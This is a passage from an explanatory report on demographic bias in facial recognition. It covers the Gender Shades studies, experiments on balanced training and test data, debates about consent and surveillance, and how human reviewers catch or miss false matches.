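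The study also could not show how often a face search returns an innocent person. Software that guesses a person's sex puts each face into one of two categories without comparing it to other faces, so it cannot produce a false match. Buolamwini and Gebru left identification to future work, but people still cite their results as evidence about it. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026), for example, links to the study for the claim that facial recognition has been less accurate for darker-skinned faces, though NIST's tests are better evidence for that.

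### The follow-up audit

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The rate was now under 2 percent for Microsoft and about 4 percent for Face++, but still 17 percent for IBM. It was higher for two companies that the first study had not covered, at 31.4 percent for Amazon and 22.5 percent for Kairos.

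IBM had announced a much lower error rate for darker-skinned women, about 3.5 percent, using its own version of the test. It had counted only the guesses its software made with a confidence score above 99 percent, whereas the audit counted all of them.

The audit showed that companies could greatly reduce these errors within months, but not how they did it. The Federation of American Scientists attributes Microsoft's improvement to more balanced data, and IBM said at the time that AI systems are only as effective as their training data. But the companies did not publish their old and new training sets, and they may have changed their training methods too. It is also uncertain whether the bad publicity caused the improvement. Amazon and Kairos are a weak comparison because nobody had tested their software in 2017, so they may have improved too.

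### From few faces to false matches

The case for representative training data in face recognition has four steps:

1. Common training sets contain few faces from some groups.
2. A model trained on few faces from a group learns less about what distinguishes its members from one another.
3. Two strangers from that group therefore tend to get a higher similarity score than two strangers from a group with many faces in the training data.
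4. If the threshold is the same for everyone, more pairs of strangers from that group score above it, and the group has more false positives.

There is good evidence that the face collections academic researchers use for training underrepresent some populations. *Mitigate Bias in Face Recognition using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Deng, 2019) reports that East Asia and India supply only 8 percent of commonly used training data, although they have 44 percent of the world's population. The imbalance arises because researchers build these collections mostly by downloading pictures of celebrities. In MS-Celeb-1M, a collection covering about 100,000 people, Wang and Deng could find only about 2,000 Indians and 5,000 people in their "Asian" category.

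Much less is known about commercial products, because developers rarely describe their training data. Gurmu and colleagues write that face recognition systems learn from datasets in which more than 80 percent of the people are light-skinned. Buolamwini and Gebru found similar proportions, but in two test collections rather than training data. Nobody outside the companies can check whether the figure is true of the data used to train the software that police or immigration officers use.

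A face recognition model learns to tell strangers apart by comparing photos of different people. Suppose one group supplies 80 percent of the people in a training set and another supplies 4 percent. If the training procedure picks pairs at random, both people will come from the larger group 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and from the smaller group 0.16 percent of the time (0.04 × 0.04). The smaller group has one-twentieth as many people, but the model gets only one four-hundredth as many examples of how its members differ. Developers can reduce this imbalance by choosing pairs less randomly.

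The Federation of American Scientists gives the extreme example of a training set with only one Black person. The model would probably learn to associate dark skin with that person and would learn nothing that helps it tell Black people apart.

Wang and Deng's measurements support the third step. An embedding can be pictured as an arrow, and the smaller the angle between two arrows, the more alike the software rates the faces. Wang and Deng trained a model on a commonly used collection of web photos and tested it on 500 people from each of four groups. The angle between a person's arrow and that of the most similar stranger in the same group averaged 67.7 degrees for white people, 62.9 for Africans, 59.7 for Indians and 55.3 for Asians. If the similarity score is the cosine of the angle, as it often is, the closest lookalike would typically score about 0.38 for a white person and 0.57 for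 an Asian person. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore produce a false match for the typical Asian person in this test but not for the typical white person.

This result fits the argument but does not prove that the shortage of faces caused the difference. When Wang and Deng trained on balanced data, strangers from the other three groups were still harder to tell apart than white strangers.

### What "representative" can mean

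A call for representative data can mean at least three things:

- The data matches a population. Wang and Deng built one training set of 2 million photos in which four racial groups appear in roughly their shares of the world's population. A developer could instead match the population of one country, or the people whom police search for.
- The data is balanced, so that each group is the same size. Wang and Deng's other training set has about 7,000 people from each of the four groups.
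- The data resembles the conditions of use. For police searches, it would include dim, blurred stills from cameras mounted above head height.

Data that matches a population may do little for minorities. If a group makes up 4 percent of a country's population, a perfectly representative training set would have the same shortage as the example above. People worried about false matches for minorities should therefore usually ask for balanced data, or at least a minimum number of people from each group.

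Balance is hard to define, however. The Federation of American Scientists asks whether Chinese and Japanese people should count as one group or two, and where people of mixed race belong. A set can also have equal numbers of Black and white people, and of men and women, but still contain few Black women. Even when the numbers are equal, the photos can differ between groups. Later researchers found that Asian and Indian faces in Wang and Deng's balanced set consistently appeared larger in the picture than the others.

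A facial recognition system trained on a demographically balanced set of celebrity portraits could still perform poorly on security camera stills like the one that led police to Robert Williams. Adding such stills to the training set would help, but it would make the set less balanced if most of the people in them were white. The three aims can therefore conflict, so a law or contract that requires "representative" data needs to specify which one it refers to.

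#### Test data

The same three meanings apply to test data, but representative test data is a separate requirement. Training data affects how the software scores faces, while test data only measures the result. A balanced test can reveal that software makes more errors for one group, but cannot correct the disparity. Software trained on unbalanced data might also pass such a test.

A test's overall error rate depends on whether its photos match the population or balance the groups, as with the Cognitec software. It also depends on how difficult the photos are. Buolamwini and Gebru chose clear, well-posed portraits and expected higher error rates on more difficult photos.

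Buyers can insist on good test data more easily than on representative training data. A police force can commission a test of a product even if the developer keeps its training data secret. The test should use images of people who are not in the training data, since the software may do unusually well on faces it was trained on.

### Objections about consent

To get more varied faces after Gender Shades, IBM created a collection called Diversity in Faces from photos that people had uploaded to Flickr. The licences allowed others to reuse the photos, but the people in them had not agreed to help train face recognition software.

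In *How do we want to be recognized?*, Toft Djanegara describes a more troubling case from 2019. Contractors working for Google asked homeless Black people in Los Angeles and Atlanta for face scans in return for $5 gift cards. Toft Djanegara relates this to "predatory inclusion", a term for programmes that claim to include marginalised people but do them more harm than good.

Developers could instead recruit people openly and pay them properly. The National Physical Laboratory recruited 401 volunteers for its tests, but Wang and Deng's balanced training set has about 28,000 people. Recruiting that many would be expensive, though a large company could probably do it.

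Developers can also make better use of existing photos by showing the model those from smaller groups more often, or by adjusting the training procedure to distinguish more strongly between individuals in those groups, as Wang and Deng did. Other researchers have added computer-generated faces. These methods reduce the need to collect new photos, but the people in the existing ones may not have agreed to their use.

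Toft Djanegara also objects that balancing a collection by race requires assigning each person to a race, often from appearance alone. Better consent would not resolve this objection. Wang and Deng assigned races with the help of recorded nationalities and software from Face++, one of the companies in the Gender Shades study. A person's race is not always visible in a photo, so some of the labels will be wrong, and software that learns to label race can also be used for profiling.

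### The argument that inclusion extends surveillance

Some critics do not want facial recognition software to get better at recognising Black people. *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (Hassein, 2017) made this argument six months before Gender Shades came out. Hassein, a software developer who wants to abolish police and prisons, expected the police and other powerful institutions to control any large system and use it against Black people, so greater accuracy would make that surveillance more effective. Hassein wanted campaigners to demand a ban on police use instead, and suggested that Black people might gain some temporary protection from software that failed to recognise them.

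Zoé Samudzi took a similar view in 2019, in The Daily Beast's *Bots Are Terrible at Recognizing Black Faces. Let's Keep it That Way*. Samudzi called it well-meaning but misguided to reply that better software would lead to fewer wrongful arrests. She argued that more accurate software would not make the system fair, because US police already arrest Black people for "fitting the description".

The weakest part of this argument is the idea that poor recognition offers protection. The largest gaps in NIST's tests are in false positives, which means that software with this problem confuses Black people with one another. These errors may lead police to an innocent person. Poor recognition would offer protection if the software mainly failed to match Black people to their own photos.

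The broader concern about surveillance is harder to dismiss because greater accuracy can encourage greater use. The Federation of American Scientists points out that a more accurate system may even produce more errors in total. If a new version cut the false positive rate by 80 percent but police ran ten times as many searches, false positives would double.

In September 2026, Gurmu and colleagues blamed unequal training data for errors, but they also objected that Black migrants are more exposed to face recognition. Earlier that year, US immigration agents used a phone app called Mobile Fortify to scan people's faces during a large operation in Minnesota. They also warned that agencies can keep such data and later use it for other purposes. Better training data might reduce the errors, but it would not change who gets scanned or what happens to the data.

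### Whether better data could make every use acceptable

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) wants to ban all police use of face recognition. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) restates the group's view that the technology is too dangerous for police "whether it is fully accurate or not". If that is right, more representative training data would not make the technology acceptable for police use.

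Guariglia also argues that officers routinely ignore the rules and arrest the most likely match without investigating. This second argument does depend on accuracy, since such an arrest does less harm if the match is nearly always right. People who mainly worry about wrongful arrests could therefore accept police use if the software and the checks became good enough, but those who object to the police being able to identify anyone at a protest would still reject it, and might find accurate software more worrying.

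The main argument against a ban is that police would lose a useful tool. The Federation of American Scientists reports that face recognition led to 2,878 arrests in the first five years that New York police used it, and that police in New Delhi used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children. These figures do not show how many of those people police would have found anyway, or how many of the New York arrests were correct.

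In its 2026 report, the Federation takes a position between the two sides. It recommends that developers make their training data more balanced, and suggests that governments could encourage them to publish a description of the data without releasing the photos. But it considers a completely unbiased dataset beyond current technology, and says policymakers must also decide where face recognition should not be used at all.

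## Experiments on training data and appearance

Researchers can test the argument for representative training data directly by training a separate copy of the same model on each of several sets of photos that differ only in who is in them, then comparing each copy's errors on each group. If the network design, training procedure and number of photos stay the same, a change in the errors must come from the change in faces or from chance.

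Most of these experiments use Wang and Deng's two training sets. The balanced one, BUPT-BalancedFace, has over 1.2 million photos in four groups labelled African, Asian, Caucasian (here called white) and Indian. BUPT-GlobalFace is larger, and its groups follow their proportions in the world's population. The usual test is Racial Faces in-the-Wild, which has 6,000 pairs of photos for each group. Half of the pairs show the same person twice, and half show two different people from the same group. The model has to decide whether each pair shows the same person, so guessing would score 50 percent. The accuracy figure counts missed matches and false matches together.

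### Leaving a group out

In *Frequency Matters*, Huber, Boutros and Damer (2025) trained one model on the whole balanced set and four more that each left out one group. The table shows each model's accuracy on each group's pairs.

| Training set | African | Asian | White | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 92.92% | 93.30% | 95.67% | 94.02% |
| No African faces | 80.25% | 92.33% | 94.88% | 93.15% |
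| No Asian faces | 92.30% | 83.97% | 95.22% | 93.32% |
| No white faces | 91.93% | 92.78% | 90.88% | 93.10% |
| No Indian faces | 92.05% | 92.73% | 95.28% | 90.17% |

Without African faces in training, the model got almost one in five African pairs wrong, up from one in 14. Removing those faces also made the training set a quarter smaller, but accuracy on each of the other three groups fell by less than one percentage point, so the smaller size explains little of the increase in errors. This strongly supports the demand for more representative data.

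Leaving a group out of the training data harmed accuracy more for some groups than for others. A model trained without white faces still got 90.88 percent of white pairs right, over ten percentage points more than the model trained without African faces scored on African pairs. One possible reason is that the groups overlap in appearance. If some people labelled Indian resemble some people labelled white, a model trained without the white group has still trained on similar faces.

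Leaving out white faces also narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups from 2.8 to 2.2 points, but accuracy fell for all four groups. A smaller gap is therefore not an improvement in itself, and a developer who reports one should also report each group's error rate.

Few real training sets leave out a group entirely. In *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification*, Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when a group's share is between none and half. They trained models on photos of 3,967 celebrities, changing the share of women in steps of 10 percentage points while keeping the total number of photos the same. Accuracy fell most when one sex was almost or completely absent. Once a sex made up about 10 percent of the people, adding more helped less. The 10 percent figure may not apply to race, but the result suggests that developers should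 first make sure no group is nearly absent, then work on exact balance.

### Equal numbers, unequal results

Even the model trained on all four groups in equal numbers got 7.1 percent of African pairs wrong, compared with 4.3 percent of white pairs. Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories*, found a similar gap when they trained their own model on the same set. It was right on 96.67 percent of white pairs, 94.88 percent of Indian pairs, 94.22 percent of Asian pairs and 93.38 percent of African pairs, so its error rate for African faces was about twice its rate for white faces.

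Balanced training data probably still helps. Huber and colleagues also tested two models that other researchers had trained on CASIA-WebFace, an unbalanced collection of web photos. Both scored about 93 percent on white pairs and about 85 percent on African pairs, a gap of 7.5 points. The balanced model's gap was less than 3 points. The comparison is rough because the models also used different networks and different numbers of photos.

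In an earlier study, *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) found that training on equal numbers of people from four racial groups gave neither the highest average accuracy nor the most even results. They drew 89 training sets from BUPT-BalancedFace, each with 5,000 people and 18 photos per person, and varied only each group's share. The equal mix scored 80.7 percent on white pairs and 71.7 percent on African pairs. A set with 30 percent African people and about 23 percent from each other group scored 79.3 and 73.0 percent, and its average across all four groups was the same as the equal mix's.

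The details of this result are uncertain. Gwilliam and colleagues reported no repeat runs for the mixes, and small changes in the mix sometimes changed the results a lot. For example, when the number of African people rose from 1,417 to 1,500, the variance between the four groups' accuracies fell from 12.2 to 8.2. With 88 other mixes tested, the equal mix would also have been unlikely to come first even if the mix made no difference.

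The broad pattern is more convincing, since 39 of the 44 mixes closest to equal had a lower variance than the equal mix. The five with a higher variance all had extra white faces. Groups whose faces are harder for a model to tell apart may therefore need more than an equal share of the training data, but the experiment can't show how much more.

Gwilliam and colleagues also trained models on one group at a time, averaging five runs of each. A model trained only on Asian faces got 71.8 percent of Asian pairs right, while models trained only on African or only on white faces got 75.0 and 76.4 percent of the same pairs right. This suggests that the number of Asian faces in the training data is not all that matters. The cause may be that Asian and Indian faces are larger than the others in the balanced training set but not in the test photos. If so, photos of 7,000 people from one group are less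 useful for training than photos of 7,000 from another.

The number of photos per person also affected accuracy, an effect that a developer who counts only people could miss. The researchers started with 2,500 people per group and ten photos of each person. They then added to one group either five more photos of each person or 1,250 new people with ten photos each. Both changes added 12,500 photos, but extra photos of the same people raised accuracy more in all but one comparison.

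Gwilliam and colleagues used 90,000 photos for each mix, and Neto and colleagues later used the whole collection. Accuracy in the later study was 16 to 23 points higher for every group, and the gap between white and African pairs was 3.3 points instead of 9. The studies used different networks, but the extra photos probably account for much of the improvement. Collecting more photos from the smaller groups, where possible, is therefore a better way to balance a set than discarding photos.

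### Balancing men and women

*Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), a review by teams at the University of Notre Dame and the Florida Institute of Technology, describes the best-known experiments on sex differences, which Albiero and others ran in 2020. Albiero's team started with a web collection of 59,563 men and 22,499 women, and discarded men until the numbers were equal. They then measured the share of true matches the model found at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000.

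Balancing the training data raised the share found for white women in booking photos from 83.1 to 88.4 percent with an older training procedure, but lowered it from 99.4 to 99.1 percent with a newer and much more accurate one. Men's photos had apparently been helping the newer model to recognise women.

The team also trained models on five sets of the same size, with women making up anywhere from none to all of the people. These are the results for white men and women:

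| Share of women in training | True matches found, men | True matches found, women |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.50% | 94.94% |
| 25% | 99.21% | 96.51% |
| 50% | 99.24% | 97.45% |
| 75% | 98.59% | 97.57% |
| 100% | 90.91% | 97.71% |

The gap between men and women was smallest when women made up 75 percent of the training data, mainly because the model did worse on men. Even the model trained only on women missed 2.3 percent of women's matches, three times the share of men's matches missed by the model trained on an equal mix. A shortage of women in the training data therefore cannot explain the remaining gap.

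Cherepanova and colleagues later found much the same in one-to-many searches. Accuracy for men and women was equal only when about 90 percent of the people in the training data were women. The team also tested untrained networks, whose internal numbers were still random. These networks also recognised men better than women, so something in the photos must have made the women harder to recognise.

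Adding more women to the gallery made searches for women less accurate, while adding more photos of each woman made those searches more accurate.

Testing a model on part of the collection used to train it can make the model look fairer than it is. If the collection has few women, the model learns less about women and makes more errors. But the test gallery also has few women, which makes the test easier and partly offsets the increase in errors.

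### Newer remedies

Neto and colleagues think that the so-called balanced sets are not balanced, because a label puts a person wholly in one group. They trained software to score how strongly each photo fitted each of the four groups. To test whether the scores mattered, they kept only half of the African people in the training set. Accuracy on African pairs was 92.8 percent with the highest-scoring half, 91.9 percent with a random half and 90.0 percent with the lowest-scoring half. For Asian people, it made no difference which half they kept.

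They then used the scores to decide whom to remove from the full set. In one version, which also considered the number of photos per person, removing 3,500 of the 28,000 people raised accuracy on African pairs from 93.4 to 94.0 percent and lowered it on white pairs from 96.7 to 96.2 percent. The average stayed the same. A version that removed half of the people produced the smallest gap, with accuracies between 91.0 and 92.2 percent, but accuracy was lower for every group than with the full set.

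Some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. Accuracy on African pairs rose by 0.4 points even when the researchers removed 1,000 people at random. The scores measure how easily software sorts a photo into a group, not the person's ancestry.

#### Computer-generated faces

Computer-generated faces could supply training images of people from any group without photographing them. In *SynthFaces* (October 2026), Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues described a generator that lets its user choose the race, age and sex of each invented person. They used it to make about 500,000 pictures of 10,000 people, divided roughly equally among groups, and trained a recognition model on them. They compared this model with models trained on two other synthetic collections, Vec2Face and HyperFace.

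Karpukhin and colleagues' main measure divides the share of true matches missed for the worst-off racial group by the share missed for everyone. A value of 1 means no group does worse than the average. Across five tests, the mean was 1.10 for the new model and 1.53 for Vec2Face. The researchers call this a 40 percent reduction, but a drop from 1.53 to 1.10 is a 28 percent reduction.

The new model was much less accurate, averaging 76.4 percent, compared with 93.5 percent for Vec2Face and 88.4 percent for HyperFace. Low accuracy can also make the fairness measure look better. If a model misses 90 percent of all true matches, the worst-off group can miss at most 100 percent, so the ratio cannot exceed 1.11. The three models also differed in their networks and number of photos, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of balance. The fairness measure covers missed matches and does not measure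 how often the model would pick out an innocent person.

Synthetic faces do not fully avoid the problem of consent either. The generator learned from the embeddings of about 50,000 real faces.

#### Training that uses group labels

*Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues, August 2026) describes a change to the training procedure rather than to the photos. A common procedure moves each photo's embedding towards a central point for that person and away from the central points of other people. The paper's method also compares photos directly. For each photo, it finds the ten most similar photos in the batch that show other people from the same ethnic group, and moves their embeddings away from that photo's. These are the pairs most likely to cause false matches. The method uses the group labels only during training,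 so police would not have to record anyone's ethnicity to use the software.

Linghu and colleagues applied one threshold to all groups, as a police system would. They scored the inequality in false match rates from 0, when all groups have the same rate, to 1, when all the false matches fall in one group. They trained two networks of different sizes on BUPT-BalancedFace. On the Balanced Faces in the Wild test set, the new method cut the larger network's score from 0.64 to 0.34 and raised the share of true matches it found from 78.0 to 79.9 percent. The smaller network's score fell only from 0.44 to 0.42.

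The results on Racial Faces in-the-Wild are less reliable. The smaller network's score fell from 0.64 to 0.58, but scores on this test move in steps of about 0.06, as they would if there were 11 false matches in total across the four groups. In that case, the whole improvement could come from one false match falling in a different group.

This approach is nevertheless the most relevant of the three to wrongful arrests, because it deals with false matches and did not reduce accuracy much in any of these tests. It also worked with an unbalanced training set, BUPT-GlobalFace, lowering the inequality score on Balanced Faces in the Wild from 0.82 to 0.66 with almost no change in the share of true matches found.

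### Hair, make-up, brightness and skin tone

To test whether a feature such as hairstyle causes a gap between groups, researchers measure the feature in every photo and select or alter the photos so that the groups no longer differ in it. They then rerun the same model. If the gap shrinks, the feature was contributing to it. Since the model is the same in both runs, its training data cannot explain the change in the gap.

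Albiero and others compared photos of women and men with nearly the same area of the face visible. In most of the booking photos they used, the face filled 25 to 45 percent of the picture for women and 45 to 70 percent for men, partly because women's hair more often covered the ears and the sides of the face. The researchers blacked out everything outside the part of the picture where women's faces usually appear, and matched each woman's photo with a man's photo that showed nearly the same area.

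*Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* reports that this removed or slightly reversed the gap in missed matches between women and men among Black and white people, and narrowed it among Asian people. This happened even though the model had learned from far more men than women, so its training data was not the main cause of that gap. Women still had more false matches than men, so hairstyles may explain why software fails to recognise a woman, but not why it confuses her with somebody else.

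Wu and Bowyer (2023), in *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, repeated the test with photos from the web. For each sex, they compared how well two models separated pairs of photos of the same person from pairs of photos of different people. For same-person pairs, matching the visible face area reduced the gap between men and women by 24 percent on average, but hardly changed it for Indian people. For different-person pairs, the gap shrank for Black people and grew for Indian and white people.

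The researchers then removed all men with facial hair. For pairs of photos of the same person, the gap grew again, and for Black people it was more than twice as large as at the start. Perhaps beards make men harder to recognise, so including bearded men had hidden part of the gap. Equalising one feature can expose the effect of another, and a result from controlled booking photos may not hold for ordinary pictures.

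The evidence on make-up is more limited. Huber and colleagues cite an earlier study that identified make-up as another source of the gap between men and women. This is plausible, because a woman may wear make-up in one photo and not in another.

#### Is darker skin the cause?

Krishnapriya and others used booking photos of African American men to test a claim often made in news reports, that face recognition makes more errors the darker a person's skin is. They compared pairs of different men whose similarity scores were high enough to cause a false match, at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, with pairs that had middling scores. If dark skin caused false matches, the high-scoring pairs should have included more dark-skinned men, but observers' ratings of skin tone were almost the same for both sets.

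The team repeated the test after using the grey background in the photos to correct the colours. The correction greatly changed the skin-tone ratings. Software had rated one man's skin as light in most of his 150 photos because they were overexposed, but rated it as medium to dark after the correction. The high-scoring pairs still had a similar distribution of skin tones to the other pairs.

The test is good evidence against skin tone as the main cause of false matches among Black men. It cannot rule out an effect over a wider range of skin tones, since almost none of the men had the two lightest ratings. It also does not cover missed matches, which badly lit photos of dark skin can cause.

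Measurements of face shape did not explain the gap between men and women either. The Notre Dame and Florida teams matched photos of men and women by the ratio of face width to height, but women's false match scores stayed higher. The teams had only 464 photos of each sex, so they could have missed a small effect.

Models may also rely on patterns that people do not notice. Huber and colleagues removed different levels of detail from photos, from broad shading to fine texture, and measured how much the similarity scores changed. In most of their models, broad patterns mattered more for African faces than for those of other groups, and this difference grew when African faces were missing from the training set. The finding does not show that relying on broad patterns causes the errors.

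### Test sets that are equal only in numbers

Wu and Bowyer argue that test sets with equal numbers of people and photos from each group can still be unfair. These numbers had little effect in one-to-one tests, where scores for 200 people with 15 photos each were much the same as scores for 50 people with 25 photos each. The difficulty of the photos matters more. If one group has more photos that are dark, blurred or show faces turned away, the model will make more errors on that group in the test even if it treats everyone alike.

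Researchers found that brightness varied widely in three photo collections used as balanced sets, including BUPT-BalancedFace and Balanced Faces in the Wild, and that nobody had controlled head pose. Some photos were also labeled with the wrong person's name, which can inflate the count of false matches.

Wu and Bowyer therefore built a new test set from an existing web collection, VGGFace2. They kept clear, evenly lit photos of people facing the camera and removed many that were labeled with the wrong name. This left 177,000 photos of 8,300 people, in groups of different sizes. To compare false match rates, they set the threshold for each test set using the rate for white men. The table shows how many times higher the rate was for other groups.

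| Group | Balanced Faces in the Wild | Unfiltered VGGFace2 sample | New test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 53.3 | 26.7 | 16.0 |
| Black women | 35.7 | 31.4 | 30.2 |
| Indian women | 33.4 | 27.3 | 25.1 |
| Indian men | 32.3 | 17.4 | 14.1 |
| Asian men | 22.5 | 14.3 | 10.0 |
| Black men | 16.1 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| White women | 8.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The unfiltered sample is a better comparison for the new set than Balanced Faces in the Wild, which looks much less fair than the new set, because the unfiltered sample has the same numbers of people and photos. Choosing better photos and correcting names cut the ratio of Asian women's false match rate to white men's from 27 to 16. For Black women, the ratio fell only from 31 to 30. Poor test photos can exaggerate some gaps considerably, but they do not explain the gap between Black women and white men.

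### From academic models to police searches

A police force that wants fewer false matches cannot rely on accuracy figures from these experiments. Linghu and colleagues point out that researchers still usually give each group its own threshold, which can hide differences in false match rates between groups. When they switched from the smaller network to the larger one, average accuracy on Racial Faces in-the-Wild rose from 95.4 to 96.0 percent and the groups' accuracies became more alike. But with a single threshold for all groups, the inequality in false match rates increased on all three of their test sets.

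These results are also rare direct evidence of how balanced training data affects false matches. On Balanced Faces in the Wild, the standard model's inequality score was 0.44 after training on BUPT-BalancedFace and 0.82 after training on BUPT-GlobalFace. On Racial Faces in-the-Wild, it was 0.64 for both. So balance may reduce the gap in false matches a lot or not at all, depending on the test. The two training sets also differ in size, so even the improvement on the first test may not be due to balance.

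The tests are small compared with a police search. Racial Faces in-the-Wild has 3,000 pairs of different people per group, too few to measure a false match rate of 1 in a million. A model could do well on those pairs and still confuse the closest lookalikes among the millions of images in a police database.

Cherepanova and colleagues tested searches, but their largest gallery covered 812 celebrities, and every person they searched for had other photos in it. Their results therefore don't cover searches for a culprit who isn't in the gallery. The photos also came from the web, not security cameras.

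Changes in training data may affect commercial software differently from academic models. An academic model trained on 28,000 people can improve a lot with more faces of any group. A company with far more photos might gain little from adding to them, or it might have a serious shortage unknown to outsiders. For example, the published tests of the software for Britain's police database cannot show whether Idemia's version improved on Cognitec's because of the training data, the training procedure or something else.

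A developer could test how training data affects false positives in its own product. It could train the software once on its current data and once with more people from the groups that have the most false positives, keep everything else the same, and submit both versions to NIST's search tests. It would not have to publish any training photos.

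## Experiments on human reviewers and witnesses

In experiments, both the reviewers who choose from a face search's candidate list and the witnesses who later look at a lineup often choose the wrong person. Researchers can measure these errors because they know which photos show the same person. Police forces often answer concerns about false matches by saying that a person checks every result. Guidance from an association of US police chiefs, quoted in *Peepers & Pixels*, calls this review "arguably the most important" step of a face search.

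### Choosing from a candidate list

The Australian Passport Office uses face searches to look for applicants who already hold a passport under another name. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) recreated this task in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. Cognitec software searched more than a million passport photos and returned the eight faces most similar to each applicant's. Half of the lists included an older photo of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say that nobody matched.

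Seven specialist examiners, who investigate suspected fraud, got 69.1 percent of the lists right. The 24 ordinary passport officers, who check such lists in their daily work, got 48.1 percent right, and 48 untrained people got 47.6 percent. Answering "nobody" every time would have scored 50 percent but caught no frauds.

The examiners' advantage matters for wrongful arrests because they chose the wrong person less often than everyone else, though they overlooked the applicant about as often. Only seven examiners took part, and they still got three lists in ten wrong, using passport photos rather than camera stills. Experience alone doesn't explain their results, since accuracy was unrelated to years in the job. Individual passport staff scored from 20 to 85 percent.

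Passport officers also make mistakes when they have only one photo to check. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports that officers asked to compare photos with people standing in front of them accepted 14 percent of the photos that showed somebody else.

Police reviewers may face much longer lists. In Robert Williams's case, each search engine returned 243 candidates. Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, found that lists of 100 images led to more false alarms and fewer correct identifications than shorter lists, for both experienced and inexperienced reviewers. Reviewers who found the right face usually did so quickly, while those who did not tended to end up guessing.

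Better software can make the reviewer's task harder. Argueta and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Clothier and others that compared candidate lists from older and newer algorithms. The newer algorithms returned strangers who were easier to confuse with the person in the probe image. Reviewers made more mistakes with these lists, whether or not the right person was on them. The search as a whole may still improve, because a better algorithm lists the right person more often. But police cannot assume that a reviewer will catch the same share of errors after an upgrade.

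### Catching false positives at different settings

The US Department of Homeland Security funded a more direct test of how well people catch the software's false positives, *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers ran good-quality portraits of about 2,100 people through four commercial algorithms to find pairs of different people whom each algorithm would wrongly match at three levels of security. The false match rate (FMR) was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 at the lowest level, and between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million at the highest. The researchers generally chose the highest-scoring pairs at each level, which were likely to be the hardest for people to tell apart.

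The 801 reviewers had no training in comparing faces. Each judged 12 pairs from one algorithm: three false positives from each level, and three pairs that showed the same person. The researchers did not tell them what the algorithm had decided.

Reviewers accepted 8.5 percent of the false positives at the lowest security level and 21 percent at the highest. They also rejected or were unsure about a third of the true matches. The share of false positives they accepted varied almost twofold among the four algorithms, although all were similarly accurate. Edakoth and colleagues concluded that human review is useful but weaker at higher security levels, and that buyers should test how well people catch a particular algorithm's errors.

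A stricter threshold is still much safer than a lower one, even though human reviewers catch a smaller share of the false matches it produces. In a million comparisons between different people, a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 1,000 produces about 1,000 false matches. If reviewers accept 8.5 percent of them, 85 remain. An FMR of 1 in 100,000 produces only ten false matches, so about two remain even if reviewers accept 21 percent.

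The study used pairs of clear portraits rather than candidate lists or blurred stills. Three-quarters of the pairs showed different people, which may have encouraged reviewers to answer "different". Trained examiners would probably have done better. But the closest stranger in a gallery of millions is likely to be a better lookalike than anyone the researchers could find among 2,100 people.

People may be better at correcting missed matches than false matches. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) points out that a missed match often has a visible cause, such as a mask or an injury, which a reviewer can take into account. A false match usually involves two people who share the features a reviewer would notice.

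### Whether a computer's verdict sways reviewers

Police reviewers usually know that the software rated two faces as similar, because it selects candidates on that basis. To test the effect of such information, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave volunteers 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw no verdict. Others read that a computer or another person had judged each pair to be the "same person" or "different people". For each pair, half of the volunteers shown a verdict saw one label and the rest saw the opposite label.

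Volunteers wrongly accepted 19 percent of face pairs showing different people when the pairs had no label, 25 percent when the label was "same person", and 17 percent when it was "different people". Labels from a computer had the same effect as labels from a person, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces than a computer's. The labels changed how much resemblance volunteers required before accepting a match, but did not make them worse at telling faces apart.

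In five experiments reported in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022), people generally matched faces more accurately with help from a simulated facial recognition system, but remained less accurate than the system alone. They often failed to correct its errors, even on pairs that people usually find easy, and they also overruled many of its correct decisions.

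In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) used software that made no errors on their 160 pairs of photos, and told participants that it had been over 99.9 percent accurate in similar tests. None of the 110 participants judged every pair correctly. Those who saw only "match" or "mismatch" were more inclined to answer "match" than those who saw a similarity score, and were too confident about borderline pairs. A score may therefore be better than a bare verdict, but because the software was always right, the experiment could not show whether a score helps people catch errors.

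Errors are also harder to spot when they are rare. Mueller and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people missed about a quarter of the mismatched pairs of faces when half of all pairs were mismatched, but nearly half of them when only a tenth were. A reviewer who usually sees correct matches may become less alert to a wrong one.

*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes the experiment most like a police search. In it, 149 members of the public acted as examiners in two robbery cases. Each case had a security camera image of a real suspect and photos of three lookalikes, all presumably innocent.

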